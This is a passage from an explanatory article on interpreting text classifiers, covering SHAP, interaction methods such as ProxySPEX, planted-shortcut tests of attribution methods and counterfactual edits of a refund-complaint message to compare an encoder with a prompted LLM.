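In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of calls by adding a third assumption, hierarchy, which means that if three words matter together, some of the pairs and single words among them usually matter too. They checked this on 20 film reviews and 20 image captions. When they took one word out of an important set, the remaining words also formed an important set more than 80% of the time.

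ProxySPEX masks words at random and records the model's scores. It then trains gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, to predict the score from which words are present. Such trees learn hierarchical interactions well because they add one word at a time to a path. ProxySPEX then calculates the coefficients directly from the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough to predict the scores almost as well as the full set.

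The number of calls is α *n* log₂ *n* for *n* words, with α between 2 and 8 in the tests, or about 1,300 to 5,300 calls for a 100-word text. ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the calls, and it predicted masked outputs 15% to 25% better than a regression on single words. At GPT-6 Luna's price, 5,300 calls would cost about 11 cents, roughly half as much as SHAP values from 100 random orders. Finding interactions is therefore now affordable for a few disputed messages, if the LLM returns usable label scores.

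However, the trees only approximate the model. If they predict its scores poorly, their interactions may differ from the model's, and they do poorly when a large group of words matters but its subsets don't. Thies and colleagues address this in ProxySHAP, which estimates the interactions in the trees' errors. Across 54 datasets, it had a lower error than ProxySPEX. They recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 players, because it becomes too noisy with more, so it suits a message divided into phrases.

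Some evidence suggests that interaction methods can find the right interactions. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) trained models to perfection on artificial languages with known grammars, and some earlier interaction methods recovered the rules, but only under specific configurations. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that SPEX has been tested on only a handful of datasets. On one of them, the human judgements used for comparison only list the relevant text and don't show how the pieces should combine.

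*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct check on a prompted LLM, GPT-4o mini (2024). The model read a trick version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is moving away from the people on the track, and had to judge the statement "You should not pull the lever". It correctly answered "True" only 8% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the word "trolley", but changing it to "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX found an interaction among four words (both uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever"), and replacing all four with synonyms nearly eliminated the error.

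This is only one text, and changing four words disrupts a familiar puzzle more than changing one, so replacing four other words would be a useful control. Still, in this case an interaction was a good guide to what would change the answer, while the top SHAP word was a poor one.

### Measures of concentration

People also try to separate keywords from context by measuring how concentrated the attributions are. These measures use each word's share, *a*ᵢ, which is its absolute SHAP value divided by the sum of all absolute values. In an invented example with a 12-word message, "refund" has a 60% share for the encoder, and the other 11 words split the rest equally. For the LLM, "nobody", "has" and "answered" have 20% each, and the other nine words split the rest equally.

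| Measure | Encoder | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Share on the keyword list ("refund") | 60% | 4% |
| Share of the top word | 60% | 20% |
| Share of the top three words | 67% | 60% |
| Effective number of words | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The last row comes from the entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread:

$$H = -\sum_i a_i \ln a_i, \qquad \text{effective number of words} = e^{H}$$

The effective number is 1 if a single word has all the credit and 12 if all 12 words have equal shares.

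The share of attribution that falls on listed keywords comes closest to answering the company's question because it depends on which words receive the attribution. Its usefulness depends on the list, which would omit "reimbursed" if nobody had thought of it. The company should also write the list before looking at the SHAP values, because it may otherwise add whatever words the encoder ranks highest.

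The top words' share of the total attribution can be measured without a keyword list, but it doesn't show whether those words are keywords. For texts of different lengths, the top 10% of words is a fairer choice than the top three. Entropy uses every word, which avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but small errors on many words can raise it. In the earlier example of masking bias, the LLM used only "refund", but the bias added 0.5 to each of the 12 words' scores, which was enough to raise the effective number of words from 1 to 8.4.

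The choice of players can matter just as much. Treating "nobody has answered" as a single player, with the sum of its words' values, lowers the effective numbers in the table to 4.5 for the encoder and 4.7 for the LLM, so the large difference in concentration came mostly from counting one phrase as three words.

Even with exact SHAP values, none of these measures can detect whether a model combines words. "Not" gets 90% of the credit in both the combining classifier and the adding classifier, so every measure of concentration is the same for both.

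A better measure is the share of the variation in the coalition scores that remains after fitting the best sum of word effects. It is 37% for the combining classifier and 0 for the adding one. A company can estimate it for any model from a few hundred or a few thousand randomly masked texts, without identifying the interactions. Random variation in an LLM's answers would also count as unexplained, so the company should score some texts twice to estimate that part and subtract it.

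### Interactions in encoders and LLMs

No published study appears to compute interaction scores for both a fine-tuned encoder and a prompted LLM on the same classification task. Kang and colleagues used both kinds of model, but on different tasks. For 8 to 15 players, Banzhaf values reached an *R*² of 0.84 with DistilBERT and only 0.38 with the LLM Llama 3.2 3B. LLMs might combine their inputs far more, but any of three other differences could also explain the gap: the LLM was answering questions, its players were sentences instead of words, and the score was the likelihood of its original answer.

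They also compared two LLMs on the trolley puzzle. Llama 3.2 3B was right 11.8% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o mini, but its strongest interactions differed and included one among "you", "haven't" and "yet". *Investigating the Impact of Conceptual Metaphors on LLM-Based NLI Through Shapley Interactions* (2025) applies Shapley interactions to LLMs performing natural language inference.

The closest comparison across the two families is *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* by Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024). They measured interactions between pairs of tokens in BERT and GPT-2, an early generative model, on the same Wikipedia text. Neighbouring tokens generally interacted more strongly in GPT-2. In BERT, interactions followed grammar more closely and were stronger between words closely linked in the sentence structure. Tokens within idioms interacted more than average in BERT, but in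 GPT-2 they did so mainly when the token to predict was further away.

These results don't fit a simple contrast between encoders that match keywords and generative models that use context. But they are weak evidence about the company's two classifiers, because both models were predicting words, with no instructions and no fine-tuning for classification, and GPT-2 could use only the text before the word it predicted.

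The company can run the missing comparison on its own message. Scoring all 4,096 coalitions would take about seven minutes with the encoder and cost about eight cents with GPT-6 Luna, if Luna returns log-probabilities. The comparison would treat "nobody has answered" as one player and measure its interaction with "refund". An interaction near zero in both models would mean that they differ only in which words' effects they add up. A strong positive interaction in the LLM but not in the encoder would support the claim that the LLM combines the request with the missing reply, at least when it scores masked versions of the message.

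## Testing a disagreement by changing the text

SHAP values and interaction scores both come from masked messages, most of which no customer would write. The company can instead test whether a model relies on "refund" by making a counterfactual edit, a realistic rewrite that changes one feature of the message and keeps the rest. If SHAP values usually predict how such edits change the score, a disagreement between two models' SHAP values is good evidence that the models rely on different features. Otherwise, the disagreement is weak evidence until the company tests both models on edited messages.

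### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can check an attribution method if they already know what a model relies on. One way to arrange this is to plant a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues did this with BERT and with LSTMs, an older type of network, in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021).

They used two datasets of film reviews and one of toxic comments. To each they added 20% more examples containing artificial tokens, with labels that followed one of three rules:

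- **One token:** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if another special token is also in the text.
- **Order:** "#0" and "#1" both appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

BERT models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts that followed the rule. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts revealed the label. Bastings and colleagues then measured what share of the shortcut tokens each attribution method ranked at the top. These are the averages for BERT over the three datasets.

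| Method | One token | Token in context | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked texts | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients on log-odds | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients on probabilities | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token's vector. It did best for BERT, but for LSTMs it found only about half the tokens in most of the two-token tests. The choice between log-odds and probabilities strongly affected integrated gradients.

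Bastings and colleagues didn't test SHAP, but they did test LIME, the closest of their methods to Kernel SHAP. LIME nearly always found the keyword when a planted rule used only one, but it missed about a quarter of the tokens when the rule combined two. Combinations are also the harder case for the company. The planted rules had no exceptions, so real shortcuts may be harder to find.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more natural shortcut. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews after putting one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. The names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, roughly 70 texts. At test time, putting the "negative" actor into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and putting the "positive" actor into negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%.

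When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted actor's name, GPT-2 misclassified every review that contained the wrong actor's name. Accuracy still fell by 4 points when names appeared in 0.1% of reviews and matched the label only 80% of the time. A few dozen complaints from a month when the refund system failed could be enough to make a classifier treat "refund" as a sign of a complaint. Because GPT-2 is a generative model, this is also evidence that such models learn to rely on keywords when trained on the task.

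Eshuijs and colleagues tested the attribution methods by comparing the planted name's score with the score of a random name in the same review. LIME separated the two better than integrated gradients and about as well as a new method that uses the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The new method did leave a wider gap between typical scores. Switching off the heads that reacted to the names reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6, which confirms that most of the shortcut depended on them.

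The random name is a useful control because any name in that position might get a high score. The company could likewise replace "refund" with "brochure" and compute the SHAP value of "brochure".

### Attributions compared with real changes

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP on features inside GPT-2 rather than on words. They trained small classifiers to recognise positive and negative film reviews from these features, then used SHAP to divide each classifier's output among the features. Finally, they changed the features one at a time and measured how much each change shifted GPT-2's output between "wonderful" and "awful".

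The correlation between the size of a feature's SHAP value and the size of its effect was only 0.26 to 0.28. The correlation for the direction of the effect was not significant. Yet for one of the classifiers, attributions from SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. Two methods can therefore agree on an attribution that poorly predicts the effect of a change.

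Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, attributions identified the changed features with an AUROC of 0.79 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When they deleted the only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.52. A plausible reason is that attributions divide credit among the words present in a text, so a deleted word gets none.

The mismatch may arise partly because SHAP explained the small classifiers while the interventions measured GPT-2's own output. The results are a reason for caution about SHAP in general, but they don't show how well word-level SHAP values would predict the effect of replacing "refund".

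The hate-speech study by Wang and colleagues is closer to the company's problem. Leave-one-out best predicted how much BERT's output changed when identity words were swapped, and methods based on the size of the gradient did best for the prompted Qwen3-4B.

They also found that a method's faithfulness did not determine how well it identified the texts where a swap mattered. So a method that describes the effects of masking well may still be a poor guide to the effects of replacing a word. Leave-one-out needs only 13 calls for the refund message, so it is worth computing alongside SHAP.

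### UNMASK

A company with a finished classifier usually doesn't know which shortcuts its training data contains. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for these shortcuts, then tests each suspected one by editing texts. Its main experiment, which used BERT and RoBERTa models trained on natural language inference, has six steps.

1. **Propose patterns.** GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and suggests superficial patterns. It writes each one as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any example, such as whether the second sentence contains "not" or "never". This produced 625 candidates.
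2. **Check the code.** Another LLM, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each line matches its description, and GPT-4o corrects the faulty ones. After removing duplicates, the program had 172 patterns.
3. **Test the association with a label.** The program keeps patterns that occur with one label more often than chance would explain, and repeats the test on separate data. It then groups overlapping patterns and selects the ten with the best scores.
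4. **Screen the classifier.** The program looks at examples that contain a pattern but have a different correct label from the one it usually accompanies. If the classifier predicts the usual label more often there than on examples without the pattern, the pattern stays. All ten passed for both encoders.
5. **Edit the texts.** GPT-4o removes the pattern with as few changes as possible while trying to preserve the correct label. The Python code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B checks the label. If an edit fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again.
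6. **Measure the effect.** The program compares the classifier's probability for the usual label before and after each edit. It counts a pattern as a shortcut if the average fall exceeds 3 percentage points and is statistically significant at the 1% level.

BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six, and these results were the same in all three training runs. The table shows five of the patterns, with the average fall for BERT.

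| Pattern | Usual label | Fall (points) | Edited pairs | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 15.0 | 106 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 11.1 | 93 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 7.9 | 421 | Yes | Yes |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradiction | 6.7 | 75 | Yes | No |
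| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 7.4 | 27 | No | No |

Of the ten patterns, "always" and "never" had the strongest association with its label. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this pattern is weak evidence for it. Its average fall was larger than that of two patterns that passed. By their calculation, a test with 27 pairs would detect an effect of this size only about a third of the time. At their 1% threshold, an 80% chance of detecting it would take about 120 pairs.

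Other results support the method. Retraining BERT to discount the confirmed patterns raised its accuracy on a test of the word-overlap shortcut from 52% to 65%. One person checked 100 edits from this experiment and a second experiment on toxic comments, and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. A full run cost about $10.

On film reviews, the patterns were mostly lists of words such as "superb" or "terrible". Ravuru and Srivastava could test 13 of them, and none passed, with average changes below one point. They regard this as the right outcome because sentiment words are central to the task. But the edits had to preserve each review's sentiment, so "superb" was presumably replaced with other praise. BERT evidently didn't depend on those particular words, but it could still depend heavily on sentiment words as a group.

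For the toxic comments, the result depended heavily on the type of edit. Removing words for race or ethnicity with UNMASK lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 48.5 points. When Wang and colleagues replaced such words with words for another group, using comments from the same source, the probability changed by only about 3 points on average. Their edit left an identity word in the text, whereas UNMASK removed it and often removed other suspicious patterns too. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat their figures as upper limits for each pattern.

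UNMASK can find only patterns that a line of code can detect. It could test the word "refund", but not the idea that a company has failed to reply, because customers express that in many ways. Ravuru and Srivastava tested UNMASK only on encoders, although the editing and measuring steps should work for any classifier that returns a score.

### Shortcuts in prompted language models

In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how planted shortcuts affect trained encoders and prompted LLMs that detect misinformation. They had an LLM rewrite true and false items so that writing style predicted the label in the training data, then reversed the connection in the test data. For example, false items might be formal in training and informal in the test.

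The table shows average accuracy over 16 datasets, in percent. For BERT and DeBERTa, Wan and colleagues trained only the classification layers.

| Model | Ordinary test | Sentiment reversed | Tone reversed | Word choice reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained | 78.1 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| DeBERTa, trained | 80.2 | 19.2 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Mistral, prompted | 53.9 | 51.9 | 54.3 | 54.3 |
| Llama 3, prompted | 58.8 | 52.6 | 56.4 | 56.9 |

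The encoders did far worse than guessing, so they must have followed the planted style almost every time. The LLMs, which Wan and colleagues describe as robust, had no opportunity to learn the shortcut and were not much better than chance to begin with. The experiment shows that prompting avoids shortcuts in the task's training data, but it does not show that prompted LLMs have no shortcuts of their own.

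In another version, the LLM rewrote items as if a young or old person, or a man or woman, had written them. The encoders' accuracy stayed at 73% to 75%. But human judges could barely identify the intended age or gender, so the rewriting had probably failed to create a usable pattern. A model's lack of reaction to an edit is informative only if the edit changed the feature.

Prompted LLMs can use shortcuts from their general training, as GPT-5.6 Luna's reliance on the names of mental-health conditions suggests. The prompt also has an influence. Wang and colleagues swapped identity words under different prompts and measured the change in Qwen3-4B's probabilities in percentage points.

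| Prompt | Race | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| With examples | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| With an instruction to be fair | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The differences are small but are in the same direction for all three groups of words. If the company adds example messages to its prompt, it should repeat its edits, because the examples could make the LLM rely more on "refund".

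### Emotions without emotion words

The claim that an LLM responds to context would be more convincing if LLMs could recognise a situation without keywords. For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 short scenes that each convey one of eight emotions without naming it. One scene suggests grief through a table set for two, an untouched plate and an urn. Keeman compared these scenes with 80 texts that contain emotion words, using six LLMs with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

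Some of Keeman's results come only from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the LLMs' internal activity. The probes separated emotional scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.999. Their AUROC for identifying which of the eight emotions a scene conveyed was 0.93 to 0.99, compared with nearly 1 for texts with emotion words. This drop was smallest for the larger models. A probe also classified none of 24 vivid but unemotional texts as emotional.

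A probe can find information that the LLM never uses to classify a text. Keeman therefore also measured how changing the LLMs' internal activity affected their classifications. Copying activity from one text into the processing of another moved the answer towards the first text's emotion in 75% to 88% of attempts when both texts contained emotion words, and in 45% to 63% when neither did. In the smallest instruction-tuned model, switching off one attention layer lowered accuracy by 52.5% with emotion words and 91.7% without them. In the larger models, almost no single attention layer had that large an effect.

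Keeman concludes that the LLMs don't merely spot keywords. The probes support this for the LLMs' internal representations, and the interventions suggest that the LLMs use some of the information in those representations when they answer. But some interventions used very few texts, and one person wrote all the scenes. Keeman also didn't test any encoders, so the study can't show that LLMs are better than an encoder like the company's at using more than keywords. The company still has to observe how its own two classifiers label natural messages.

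### Two edits of the refund message

The original message is "I asked for a refund three weeks ago and nobody has answered." The company makes two edits:

- **Edit A:** "I asked for a brochure three weeks ago and nobody has answered."
- **Edit B:** "I asked for a refund three weeks ago and it arrived within an hour."

Edit A removes only the keyword, while Edit B removes only the reason to complain, which is the missing reply. The log-odds of "complaint" should fall more under Edit A if the model relies on the keyword, and more under Edit B if it relies on the missing reply.

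| If the model relies on | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| The keyword "refund" | Falls | Little change |
| The missing reply | Little change | Falls |

Suppose the two classifiers return these log-odds (the numbers are invented).

| Model | Original | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 2.4 | −0.8 | 2.1 |
| LLM | 4.0 | 3.5 | −3.2 |

The encoder's score falls by 3.2 after Edit A and by only 0.3 after Edit B. The encoder wrongly labels an unanswered request as "other" and a fast refund as a complaint. The LLM's score falls by 0.5 after Edit A and by 7.2 after Edit B, and the LLM labels both messages correctly. These results match the direction of the SHAP values for both models. The encoder relies on "refund" and needs better training messages, such as thank-you notes that mention refunds.

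A model's score may instead fall after both edits or after neither. In either case, the company should also try a message with both changes: "I asked for a brochure three weeks ago and it arrived within an hour."

| Edit A | Edit B | Both changes together | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Little change | Not needed | Relies on "refund" |
| Little change | Falls | Not needed | Relies on the missing reply |
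| Falls | Falls | Falls by about the sum of the two | Relies on both and adds their effects |
| Falls | Falls | Falls no further than after one edit | Needs both at once |
| Little change | Little change | Falls | Either one is enough |
| Little change | Little change | Little change | Relies on something else, such as "three weeks ago" |

If Edit A raises the score, "refund" was counting against "complaint", perhaps because the model associates the word with routine requests.

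The company can then compare the two models.

| Result | What it means for the SHAP disagreement |
|---|---|
| Encoder reacts only to Edit A, LLM only to Edit B | The models rely on different things, as the SHAP values suggested |
| Encoder reacts only to Edit B, LLM only to Edit A | The models rely on different things, but the SHAP values were misleading for both |
| Both react only to Edit A | Both rely on "refund", and the LLM's SHAP values hid this |
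| Both react only to Edit B | Both rely on the missing reply, and the encoder's SHAP values were a false alarm |
| Both react to both edits | Both use the keyword and the context, perhaps in different proportions |
| One reacts to both edits, the other to one | They have one feature in common and differ on the other |
| One reacts to neither edit, the other to at least one | They respond differently, but the first model needs further tests |
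| Neither reacts to either edit | The edits don't explain the disagreement, so try both changes together |

If both models react only to Edit A, switching to the LLM won't solve the problem, even if its SHAP values look sensible. If both react only to Edit B, this message gives the company no reason to replace the encoder. In either case, the SHAP disagreement must come from the measurement or from how the models score masked fragments.

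When both models react to both edits, the company should compare the ratio of the two falls in each model, as it does with SHAP values. For example, falls of 3 and 1 in one model and 1 and 3 in the other would be a real difference in emphasis.

### What else the edits change

Changing "refund" to "brochure" also adds a new word, and the score may fall just because of that word if the model associates brochures with enquiries. Waiting three weeks for money is also more serious than waiting for a brochure, so a model that interprets the message correctly might lower its score a little. Using several replacements, such as "form", "catalogue" and "replacement part", reduces the chance that one word's associations decide the result.

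Edit B changes even more, because it removes the phrase "nobody has answered", adds good news and makes the delivery sound unusually fast. The model's score could fall because it detected that the problem had gone, or only because a negative phrase had disappeared. The company can separate these explanations by changing the ending to "and my inbox is still empty", which still implies that no reply came but doesn't use the phrase. If the LLM's score stays high, the LLM isn't just matching that phrase.

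Some change in the score is normal after any edit. Replacing "asked for" with "requested" gives a baseline, because it should not affect whether the message is a complaint. If that edit lowers the encoder's score by 2, a fall of 3 after Edit A is much weaker evidence.

### How many messages to edit

Even a clear result for one message may not apply to others. The company should collect messages in which customers ask for refunds and get no reply, make the same two edits to each, and have someone check that the new texts sound natural and have the intended label. The number of messages it needs depends on how small an effect it wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting an average fall of *δ* at the 5% significance level, it needs approximately

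$$n \approx 7.85\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

pairs, where *s* is the standard deviation of the falls. If *s* is 3 on the log-odds scale, about 20 pairs are enough for an average fall of 2, about 70 for a fall of 1, and about 280 for a fall of 0.5. A pilot with 20 or 30 messages gives a rough value for *s*.

Comparing the two models requires a separate test, even if the fall is statistically significant for the encoder and not for the LLM. In the UNMASK results, the pattern with "and" or "but" had a *p*-value of 0.001 for BERT and 0.10 for RoBERTa in one pair of training runs. Ravuru and Srivastava call RoBERTa immune to the pattern, but 75 pairs may have been too few to confirm a weaker effect. The company should subtract one model's fall from the other's for each message and test whether the average difference is zero. If one model is much more confident, the scores should be adjusted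 first.

The company can use the same messages to check whether SHAP is useful for these classifiers. For each model, it can correlate the SHAP value of "refund" in the original messages with the drop in score after Edit A. A high correlation would justify using SHAP to find other messages where the keyword may have decided the label. If the correlation is near zero even though the SHAP values and score drops vary widely, the company will have to keep testing messages by editing them.
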